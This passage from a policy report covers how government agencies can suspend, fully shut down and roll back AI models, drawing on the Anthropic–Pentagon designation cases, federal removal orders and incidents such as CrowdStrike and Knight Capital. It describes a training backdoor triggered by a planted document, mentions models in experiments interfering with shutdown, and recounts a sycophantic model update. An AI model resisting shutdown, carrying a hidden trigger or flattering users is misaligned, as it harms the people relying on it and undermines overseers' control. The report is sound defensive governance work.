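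On this view, the developer should therefore be able to cut off access without asking. Anthropic relied on something like the first premise in its talks with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the limits the company proposed came from understanding how its models behave and fail, though he was defending limits on use, not a power to shut models down. New York's 22-month delay in withdrawing its chatbot supports the third premise.

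The main problem with this argument is that the developer knows only part of what the decision requires. It may have the best estimate of p, the probability that the model is unsafe, but the agency knows what the model is doing at that moment and what would happen if it stopped. For example, a developer that cuts off a faulty model may not know that an ambulance service is using it.

Supporters of developer control can reply that a warning achieves nothing if the agency ignores it, and that a company shouldn't have to keep running a model on its own machines when it has good reason to think the model is dangerous. These arguments are persuasive when the developer hosts the model, but the case for developer control is much weaker on an isolated network, where the developer can't monitor the model or stop it.

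The case against a private switch also has three premises:

1. Some public services can't stop suddenly without serious harm.
2. Whoever holds a switch can use it for reasons unrelated to safety, or lose control of it to an attacker.
3. Officials answer to courts and voters for keeping a service running, while a company answers mainly to its owners.

A state shouldn't depend on an off switch controlled by a private company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memo that Anthropic could try to disable its model in the middle of a military operation. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the Pentagon's response went beyond the law, but agreed that Claude raised concerns about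 vendor reliability.

But a state that removes the vendor's switch still depends on the vendor for new versions and for news of faults. It also becomes the only party able to stop the model, and governments have often been slow to do so. A defender of state control can answer the first point by noting that if a vendor withholds the next version, the current one keeps working while the agency looks for a replacement, whereas a remote switch stops the service at once.

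Developers should have to report faults early. Governments should decide how to respond and, because they can be slow, need to be set up to act quickly. A benefits office can't expect that much control over a hosted model. The vendor will be able to switch it off whatever the contract allows, so the office needs a substitute for the model.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon depended partly on how much control a vendor keeps. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, after it refused to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. He relied on two statutes, and the challenge under each went to a different court.

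Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 17 March, Michael had declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government eventually argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

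Lin answered that many software vendors could do the same, and that the government had no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning it. The law was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, and set the designation aside. The ruling offers little guidance on hosted models because the evidence concerned weights that Anthropic had already handed over.

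The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The second statute, from 2018, has a broader definition, which the majority read as covering anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even without a bad motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

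Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". On this view, a vendor has control even over a model it can't reach, because the customer will eventually need the next one. The same applies to any vendor whose model replaces Claude at the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had also stressed that such models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that this concern isn't specific to Anthropic either.

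Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing the limits in its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes the ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that, under the ruling, a contractor would count as a risk if it were willing and able to enforce limits on a product's functioning that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

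This may affect safety as well as contract disputes. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could arguably treat a clause reserving that right as a supply-chain risk too, even if the vendor meant well, so a cautious vendor might leave it out.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that the decision applies nationwide because the D.C. Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over such designations (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).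 The designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree.

### A backdoor on an isolated network

Neither court had to consider a vendor with a good reason to stop its own model. Suppose that at 1 a.m. a vendor's security team confirms that someone planted a backdoor in a model during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called a trigger. A copy of the model is running on an isolated military network, where analysts use it to summarise intercepted documents. An attacker could put the trigger in a document and wait for an analyst to load it.

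The Pentagon's tests may well have missed the fault. They check the model's answers to realistic prompts against a baseline, and a backdoored model can pass if none of those prompts contains the trigger. Michael's worry about poisoned versions therefore has some technical basis, even though the government had no evidence that Anthropic would make one.

The vendor can't reach the government's copy of the model, so only the government can switch it off, and it won't know to do so until the vendor calls. The vendor therefore needs a phone number for someone who answers at night and has the power to act. It also needs staff with security clearances, because the conversation may reveal where the model is running and what it is used for.

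Three arrangements could govern what happens after a fault is found. Under advance authorization, the government decides beforehand that certain findings, such as confirmed tampering with the weights, lead to immediate suspension. Under a duty to notify, the vendor must report the fault by a deadline, and the government then decides whether to suspend the model. Two-party approval requires a vendor official and a government official to agree before anyone stops the model.

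Suppose the call takes 30 minutes to reach the right officer and disabling the model takes an hour. Suppose also that a new government decision takes two hours and getting both parties to agree takes four.

| Arrangement | Time from discovery to shutdown | Model off at |
|---|---|---|
| Advance authorization | 1.5 hours | 2.30 a.m. |
| Duty to notify within 24 hours; vendor calls at once | 3.5 hours | 4.30 a.m. |
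| Duty to notify within 24 hours; vendor uses the full deadline | 27 hours | 4 a.m. the next day |
| Two-party approval | 5.5 hours | 6.30 a.m. |

Authorizing an officer in advance to suspend the model is the fastest option, but it depends on a narrow list of triggers. "Confirmed tampering with the weights" is specific enough, but "serious concern about misuse" is so broad that a contract dispute could trigger a shutdown. The officer also has to verify any call reporting a trigger, for example by calling back on a known number, because an enemy could disable a military system by faking a warning. A commander in the middle of an operation may need the power to delay the suspension for a short, fixed time.

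A duty to notify is still necessary, because an authorization that depends on the vendor's findings has no effect if the vendor doesn't report them. The vendor should have to give notice within an hour or two of confirming a problem, and to call before confirmation if it has strong suspicions. Even the shortest deadline in the state laws, 24 hours, would leave the analysts exposed for a full working day.

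Two-party approval is a poor way to stop a model, since either party can block the decision by refusing or being unavailable. The Pentagon has already objected to a similar arrangement. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its usage limits if officials called in real time to ask, which he described as an approval role in military operations. Two-party approval is more useful for steps that can wait, such as deleting the only copy of the weights or returning a repaired model to service.

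The best arrangement for the isolated network combines a short deadline for the vendor's call with advance authorization for government staff to suspend the model. This also fits NSPM-11, because the vendor never gains the ability to turn the model off. For a hosted military model, the vendor would have to shut the model down itself, and the government would need to accept advance approval as sufficient. The government and vendor also have to stay in contact during a dispute. If the Pentagon ends a contract while copies are still running, it can use the memorandum's waiver for threat intelligence to keep receiving warnings.

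### Why a duty officer needs the power to suspend

The vendor's call is wasted if the person who answers has to wait for a board before suspending the model. The same applies to the benefits office. Suppose its weekly check raises an alarm at 1 a.m. and the board can't meet until 9. Given the alarm, the probability of a serious fault is about 14%, so leaving the model on for those eight hours has an expected cost of 0.14 × $2 million × 8/24, or about $93,000. Suspending it costs $50,000, even if no substitute is available.

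A named officer on a rota, with a deputy, should hold this power under a written delegation that lists the triggers. The officer may restrict or suspend the model but not retire it, cancel the contract or delete records. The board reviews every suspension within a day and decides when the model returns. Since about 86% of these first alarms are false, the delegation should also protect an officer who suspends the model in good faith. An officer blamed for each false alarm will soon go back to waiting for the board.

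The officer shouldn't be the person who promotes the project or negotiates with the vendor. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment before the designation of Anthropic. Michael wrote it instead, while also handling the contract talks, and Lin found that this broke the department's rules. A conflict of interest can also lead a project's sponsor to keep a bad model running.

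A temporary suspension is legally safer than a termination. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude "until further guidance", and Judge Lin rejected the claim that this was an unlawful sanction because nothing showed that the department had made a final decision. Lin still ruled against the department on the constitutional claims because it was carrying out a retaliatory order. The officer should therefore record the evidence and the reason for acting before consulting the vendor. The D.C. Circuit accepted that urgency can justify giving notice afterwards, but Lin found that the government had shown no urgency.

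The officer also needs the technical means to switch the model off. These are an account with permission to block the model, tested at night, and a contractor's emergency number for any copy the agency can't reach itself.

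## Disabling every copy and connection

When the duty officer at the benefits office blocks the model at 1 a.m., new claims stop reaching it, but other parts of the deployment keep running. The agent still has a working password for the case record, and the contractor's letter-writing tool still has its own connection. An overnight job may start at 3 a.m. and send the model a batch of claims by another route. Shutting the model down completely takes six steps.

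| Step | What the office does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new requests | Blocks the model on the network and closes staff accounts | The faulty model keeps sorting claims |
| 2. Stop agents and scheduled jobs | Pauses them and lists what each task had completed | Tasks stop halfway, or start again when a connection returns |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys that the agent uses in other systems | Leftover software, or an attacker with a stolen key, can still change case records |
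| 4. Isolate stored copies | Moves weights, fine-tuned versions and backups to storage that no service can load from | A technician restores the withdrawn model by accident |
| 5. Preserve logs | Turns off automatic deletion and copies the records of requests, answers and actions | Nobody can find the claims that the model got wrong |
| 6. Confirm the shutdown | Checks that nothing still calls the model | A forgotten tool goes on using it |

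Technicians can quickly block requests to a model if all requests pass through a software layer called a gateway. An agent needs more care because it works in other systems. Cancelling its password doesn't always end sessions that are already open, so technicians have to close those too. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so these controls should work from outside the model.

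An office that runs downloaded weights may have copies in a test environment, on a developer's laptop and in nightly backups. It may also have fine-tuned versions, which it has trained further on its own claims. The office should isolate all of these before deleting any, since investigators may need them. If the office uses a hosted model, the vendor stores any fine-tuned versions and has to disable them when the office asks.

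Logs come fifth in the table, but some evidence disappears as soon as a machine loses power. In December 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian government networks, had to weigh preserving evidence against acting quickly. Attackers had put malicious code into Orion, a SolarWinds product that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* required agencies with the right expertise to copy the affected machines' memory before disconnecting them. Agencies without that expertise had to disconnect the machines at once. Under later guidance, a disconnected machine should stay powered on if the agency could collect evidence from it or was looking for someone who could.

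The evidence also affected which agencies could bring Orion back. Under January 2021 guidance, an agency that had run an affected version could rebuild it only after a forensic investigation found no sign that the attackers had gone beyond initial contact. If they had gone further, the agency had to keep the machines disconnected until it consulted CISA. A benefits office that suspects tampering would need its logs for the same purpose, so it should stop deleting them automatically as soon as it has blocked the model.

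### A half-finished agent task

Suppose the agent handles an incomplete claim in four stages. It puts a hold on payment, writes to the employer for the missing information, reads the reply, and updates the record and lifts the hold. A separate, non-AI program rejects any claim still on hold after ten days.

The officer blocks the model while an employer's reply is on its way. The reply arrives in a mailbox that only the agent reads. On the tenth day the program rejects the claim, although the employer had confirmed everything the claimant said.

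If one in five of the office's 50 claims an hour is incomplete, and employers take five days to reply on average, the agent has about 1,200 claims open at any moment (10 an hour × 24 hours × 5 days). If the office only blocks the model, the program could reject all of them within ten days.

To stop the agent properly, the office also has to pause the rejection program and give clerks a list of open claims with the last completed stage of each. The agent's software should update that list as it works, because nobody can get the information from the model once it is switched off.

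Unfinished tasks can also run twice, because many agent programs automatically retry failed steps. If the connection fails after a letter has gone out but before the software has recorded it, the agent will send the letter again once the office connects a substitute model. A duplicate letter is a nuisance, but the office has to recover a duplicate payment from the claimant. The usual remedy is to give every action a unique number so that the receiving system can refuse a repeat.

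How abruptly the office should stop the agent depends on the suspected fault. If the model is making mistakes in the fraud queue but the agent's work looks sound, the office can let the agent finish the tasks it can complete in a few minutes. If someone may have tampered with the model, the office should revoke the agent's password immediately and have clerks lift the holds by hand.

### Uses that inventories miss

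The officer can shut down only the connections that someone has recorded. An inventory entry such as "drafts letters to claimants" is little help in an overnight emergency unless it also names the model and version the tool uses. Even then, the supplier may have changed the model since the office wrote the entry.

Models inside purchased software are easy to overlook. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered agencies to remove products made by the Russian security company Kaspersky. The order, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, expressly excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, so an agency could comply in full and still be running Kaspersky code.

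A 2026 DHS order against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). That is the right scope for a dangerous model, but such products are harder to find. A supplier can run DeepSeek's published weights on an American cloud, where neither the product's name nor its network traffic would reveal the model.

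Contractors' tools often run on machines the agency never sees. During the SolarWinds response, each agency had to list its systems hosted by outside organisations and contact the hosts directly. If a host found an affected version, the customer agency had to report it to CISA, unless the host was another federal agency, in which case the host reported it. Deciding beforehand who reports keeps each side from assuming the other has done it.

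Removal orders also don't apply to all contractors equally. *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers an order to remove backup and security software made by Acronis. A contractor that learns of such an order must make a reasonable inquiry into its supply chain. It then has three business days or 72 hours, depending on the clause in its contract, to report any covered product it finds. But the order applies to an older contract only if the agency modifies that contract. A benefits office that wants its letter-writing contractor to drop a model overnight would need to put that duty in the contract from the start.

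Staff may also reach a withdrawn model through their own accounts. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that bars DeepSeek from government-issued devices, contractors' work on state equipment and state wireless networks. A caseworker with a personal phone and a mobile data plan could still paste a claim into the app. No technical block will work on that phone, so the office has to explain to staff why the model is off limits and give them something else to use.

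Models built from the withdrawn one are even harder to trace. A fine-tuned copy may have a new name but keep most of the original weights, possibly including a backdoor. A company may also have trained a separate model on the withdrawn model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Bot Mutiny, three US security agencies said in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models for this purpose. A benefits office is unlikely to discover by itself that its model was built from another. A distilled model may pick up a fault that shows in the original's answers, but it won't pick up a security hole in the vendor's servers.

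Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many tools an inventory has missed. Suppose network records show 40 tools that call the model, a staff survey finds 30, and 24 tools appear in both. The survey found 24 of the 40 tools in the network records, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the tools, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two searches together found 46 (40 + 30 − 24), so about four are still missing. The true number will be higher if both searches tend to miss the same tools, as they might with a contractor's cloud service.

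### Five federal removal orders

CISA's director can issue emergency directives covering federal civilian agencies' systems, including those that other organisations run for them. Pentagon, intelligence and other national security systems are exempt. The directives don't bind state governments either, so a state benefits office would have to act on its own authority. The DeepSeek and Acronis orders rest on a separate 2018 law, which grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

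| Product and date of order | Deadline | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky security software, 2017 | Search within 30 days, plan within 60, start of removal at 90 | Products found, number of machines and search method; then a status report every 30 days until removal is complete |
| SolarWinds Orion, 13 December 2020 | Disconnect or power down immediately | Attestation by the department's chief information officer by noon the next day |
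| Ivanti remote-access products, 31 January 2024 | Disconnect by 11.59 p.m. on 2 February | Notice to CISA the following Monday |
| DeepSeek products, summer 2026 | Remove immediately or seek an exception, with requests due within 60 days | None mentioned in press accounts |
| Acronis software, 31 July 2026 | Remove within 180 days | Contractors report covered products within three business days or 72 hours |

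The deadlines differ partly because the products did different jobs. An agency that deleted its Kaspersky antivirus software overnight might have had nothing to replace it, so each removal plan had to list the security controls the agency would lose, the proposed replacements and the costs. Attackers were already exploiting Orion, and disconnecting it was the only known remedy, so agencies had to give up some network monitoring at once.

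CISA issued its Ivanti order after two more vulnerabilities were discovered in products that officials had warned about on 19 January. Officials had identified about 15 agencies that used the products, according to GovExec's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024). After disconnecting the devices, agencies also had to keep looking for intruders on any system that had recently been connected to them and audit privileged accounts, as SC Magazine's *Federal agencies have until Feb 3 to disconnect Ivanti VPNs* reported. In *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024), FedRAMP told cloud providers holding federal information that the directive covered them too, and that unaffected providers could skip further action only if they had already reported that they were unaffected. Explicit reports are useful because a provider that reports nothing may not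 have checked.

In the SolarWinds case, CISA's first directive covered a wide range of Orion versions. Five days later, CISA narrowed it with guidance that separated the versions containing the malicious code from those that didn't. An agency that hears of a backdoor in one version of a model can likewise suspend every version it uses, then restore the unaffected ones as evidence comes in.

Removing Orion didn't necessarily remove the attackers, because they had also broken into networks in ways unrelated to the software. The original directive required agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and to reset every password that Orion used or stored. An agency withdrawing a compromised model should likewise reset any password that appeared in the model's prompts or files.

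DHS took much longer to publish the two orders of 2026. It published the DeepSeek order on 20 October but had signed it months earlier. Bot Mutiny gives the signing date as 24 July, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives it as 26 June. DHS signed the Acronis order on 31 July and published it on 30 October, a month after the deadline for requesting exceptions. Agencies may have received both orders directly, but a contractor who relied on public notices would have kept using the products for about three months.

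Split authority caused a longer delay. Under the 2018 law, separate officials issue orders for intelligence, civilian and defence systems. The Director of National Intelligence acted against Acronis in September 2025, ten months before DHS did the same for civilian agencies. Some agencies acted against DeepSeek without waiting for a central order. The Commerce Department had blocked it by 2025, Johnson noted, and South Korea had restricted it on government computers in February of that year, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

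### How completely agencies comply

The public record makes it hard to tell how many agencies met these deadlines or how much they removed. For Kaspersky, DHS said it would rely on agencies' own reports and independent checks, but CISA's page on the directive gives no totals. The SolarWinds attestations were due within a day, so they can't have rested on a thorough search in every department. The Acronis deadline isn't until 27 January 2027.

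Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the DHS inspector general did measure compliance with a different kind of directive. Issued in December 2024, it gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt a list of secure settings for their cloud software, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Of 102 agencies, 88 did not implement every mandatory policy, and 78 were still non-compliant in February 2026. Federal law requires agencies to follow CISA's directives, but the inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make them comply fully and on time.

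The figures should be read with caution because an agency that missed a single policy counted as non-compliant. Agencies may well have done better with Orion and Ivanti, since disconnecting one product is simpler than changing many settings and an active attack adds urgency. But removing a model that dozens of services depend on requires many small changes by many people. That is closer to carrying out the settings directive than to disconnecting a device, so an agency shouldn't assume that a central order will get the work done.

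The DeepSeek order may be harder to check than the Kaspersky directive was. Agencies that found no Kaspersky products still had to tell DHS so and explain how they had searched. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson mentions a similar duty for DeepSeek. Without one, DHS can't easily distinguish an agency that has no DeepSeek products from one that never looked inside its purchased software.

### Proving that an AI model is gone

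Much of this procedure would work for AI models. A central body can warn every agency at once, set a deadline in hours and require a named official to attest that the work is done. Contractors can certify in writing that they have stopped using the model, as some had to during the removal of Claude in 2026. A report that includes the search method is more useful than a statement that the work is done, because a reviewer can identify places that nobody searched.

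Scanning for files is less useful. The SolarWinds directive gave agencies the hash of a malicious file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so technicians could search their machines for a match. When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the agency has no model file to find. Downloaded weights are stored in files, but fine-tuning or compressing them changes the hash, so a search for the original hash would miss the altered copies.

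For a hosted model, the evidence has to come from other records:

- the vendor's count of requests from the agency's accounts since the shutdown;
- the agency's network logs, which show traffic to the vendor's addresses;
- invoices and expense claims, which can reveal subscriptions that technicians didn't know about;
- written answers from contractors about the models behind their products.

Each of these has gaps. The vendor can't count requests that a contractor makes through its own account unless the contractor identifies them, and the agency's network logs show only a connection to the contractor. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their traffic while removing DeepSeek and Acronis products. This monitoring could reveal staff using DeepSeek's own app, whose servers are in China, but probably not a purchased tool running DeepSeek's weights elsewhere.

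Technicians should keep the block in place and record every request it refuses. Each refused request points to a tool or scheduled job that somebody forgot. Technicians can also send a harmless test request through every known route and check that each one fails.

A few quiet days prove less than they seem to. Suppose a forgotten tool calls the model at random times, r times a day on average. The probability of seeing no call in t days is

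P(no call) = e^(−r × t)

If the tool makes an average of one call a day, the chance of seeing no calls in three days is about 5%, so three days without a call is fairly good evidence that the tool doesn't exist. If it averages one call a month, that chance is about 90%, and the office would have to watch for 90 days to bring it down to 5%.

Scheduled jobs are more predictable. The office can monitor one full cycle, which takes a month for a month-end job and three months for a quarterly report. Technicians can work faster by reading the job schedules and searching the code for the model's name, but only for systems whose schedules and code the office can see.

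## Rolling back to an earlier version, and what rollback leaves undone

Once a faulty model is off, the quickest way to restart the service is often to return to an earlier version. The office must still have that version and be able to restore everything it ran with, and that version must not have the same fault. People whose claims the faulty version has already decided need a separate remedy.

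### Saving the whole deployment

Version pinning gives the benefits office a specific version to return to. Each request to a hosted model includes the model's name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and an updated model gets a new ID. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever version is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 and will keep changing it regularly. An office that relies on an alias may get a different model overnight and have nothing in its own records to show when the change happened.

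A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are pinned, because Anthropic can still change the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and selects the words of an answer. These changes occasionally cause minor differences, but faults in the software can be serious. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Rolling back to an older model may not avoid such bugs, because the older model may run on the same infrastructure.

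Prompts and settings matter too. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much a model works through a problem before answering. It restored the old setting on 7 April, according to The Decoder.
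- On 26 March it released a change with a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like random variation, and Anthropic at first couldn't reproduce the problems in its own tests. A customer who switched from Opus 4.7 back to Opus 4.6 would still have been affected by the harmful instruction, because it applied to both models.

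The office should therefore save every part of the deployment together under one release number:

- the exact model version and its settings;
- the prompts;
- the search index, with the date of each legal text in it;
- the agent's tools and permissions;
- any memory the agent has built up from earlier cases;
- the rules that other software applies to the model's output.

If each of these six parts has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations (2⁶). The office has probably tested only two of them, the complete old release and the complete new one. Restoring only the old model creates one of the 62 combinations that the office has probably not tested.

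Two parts, the search index and the agent's memory, need extra work. If benefit rates rose on 1 October and the fault began on 3 October, restoring September's search index would bring back the old rates. The office should keep legal updates separate from other changes so that technicians can reapply them. Notes that the agent wrote to memory after the fault began may contain its mistakes, so the office should restore a copy of the memory from before the fault and have clerks check anything newer.

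### Releasing a new version in stages

A staged release limits the damage from a bad version and makes rollback easier, because most of the service is still running on the old one. Suppose the office sends a random 5% of its 1,200 daily claims to a new version, and clerks check all 60 of them. The old version wrongly sends 2% of claims to the fraud queue. The new one wrongly sends 6%, but nobody knows that yet.

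In one day the clerks would find about four errors instead of one, a difference that could be chance. Over five days they would expect 18 errors from the faulty version but only 6 from a version as good as the old one. The office could set its software to return every claim to the old version if the count reaches 12 in that time. This rule would catch the faulty version about 95% of the time and roll back a sound one about 2% of the time. Even if the rule were not triggered, the trial would wrongly flag only about 18 claims, compared with 360 in a full release over the same five days.

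Automatic reversal fails if the office measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the user trial and standard evaluations looked good. Neither measured sycophancy properly, and a rule that reversed the update when users disliked it would probably not have triggered.

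OpenAI began releasing the faulty version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

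A benefits office could also change a prompt within minutes, but it would have little time to test the new wording. If the fault leads to false accusations of fraud, the office should take the model off the affected queue until the rollback is complete.

### When reversing the change isn't enough

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers took days to recover. The update contained a new detection rule that needed 21 pieces of data, but CrowdStrike's software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position.

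According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and reversed it at 05:27. The reversal protected computers that hadn't yet received the update. On a machine that kept crashing, someone had to restart Windows in safe mode and delete the update file. GeekWire reported Microsoft's estimate that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

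CrowdStrike's customers could run the latest sensor software or either of the two previous releases. But that choice didn't cover detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent out separately and without a staged release. The company has since introduced staged releases for the rules and let customers decide when to install them. An agency that pins its model to one version should ask its vendor which other parts of the system can still change suddenly.

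The recovery was slow because the fault had damaged the machines that needed the correction. An AI agent could do something similar by deleting files or locking staff out of their accounts. The office therefore needs backups of the systems the agent can change, and a way to restore them that doesn't depend on the agent or its passwords.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made a fault in its trading system worse by rolling back. On 27 July 2012 it began installing new trading code on eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't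 retest the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag in the old way and kept sending orders that it had already filled. Staff looking for the cause uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the same fault began there too. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US financial regulator, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

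The staged release hadn't exposed the problem, because the programme that used the flag hadn't started. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before trading opened at 9.30, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the orders, and no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

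A benefits office could make the same mistake with its claim codes. Suppose the new release marks incomplete claims with a 3, but the old release used 3 for suspected fraud. If technicians restore the old release while marked claims are still waiting, it will send them to the fraud investigators. Before rolling back, the office should suspend the model and deal with the waiting claims. It should then restart with a small batch. It should also rehearse the rollback on current claims, because old test cases wouldn't contain codes from the new release.

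### How long the earlier version remains available

An office can't roll back to a hosted model that the vendor has retired. Vendors publish their notice periods in documents such as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. OpenAI and Microsoft publish similar rules.

| Service | Minimum notice of retirement | Effect on rollback |
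|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests to a retired model fail |
| OpenAI's own platform | 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get only 2 weeks | Fine-tuned versions close with the model they came from |
| Microsoft's Azure Government | 60 days | The replacement arrives about 30 days before the old model retires |
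| AWS's Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | During the notice period, customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model |

These periods can change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still promised at least six months. OpenAI and Microsoft can also retire a model sooner for safety, security or compliance reasons, which may remove the version an agency planned to roll back to.

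An office can roll back only between the day it switches to the new version and the day the old one is retired. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An office that spent 40 days testing a replacement would have switched on 9 November and had 21 days to go back. If appeals revealed a fault ten weeks later, the old version would be gone. Azure Government customers may have little more time, because Microsoft typically keeps only one version of a model in its government clouds, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives, and doesn't grant extensions.

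Automatic upgrades can also leave an office with no earlier version to restore. Microsoft lets customers of its standard service choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, only when the current version retires, or never, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Upgrading only at retirement keeps the service running, but the office gets a new model on the day it loses the old one. It should switch earlier, while it can still reverse the change.

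Retirement dates also depend on where the model runs. OpenAI told customers on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on its own platform on 14 January 2027. In May 2026, Microsoft listed the same model as available in Azure Government until 14 October 2027. The office's inventory should therefore record the host as well as the model.

A reserve version sits idle most of the time, so the office could lose access to it under AWS's 15-day rule. Sending it a few test claims every week should preserve access and would also confirm that it still works. The office should keep prompts and test results on its own systems, since vendors can close the services that store them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its stored-prompt feature and evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026. Downloaded weights have no retirement date. If no earlier version remains, the office could also switch to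 another vendor's model.

### Rolling back a compromised model

If someone has tampered with a model, the previous version may be affected too. The safe version to restore is the last one from before the tampering, so investigators have to work out when it began. They may be able to do this when an intruder has changed the office's prompts or search index, because login records and dated copies help narrow down when the change was made. Tampering with training data is much harder to date.

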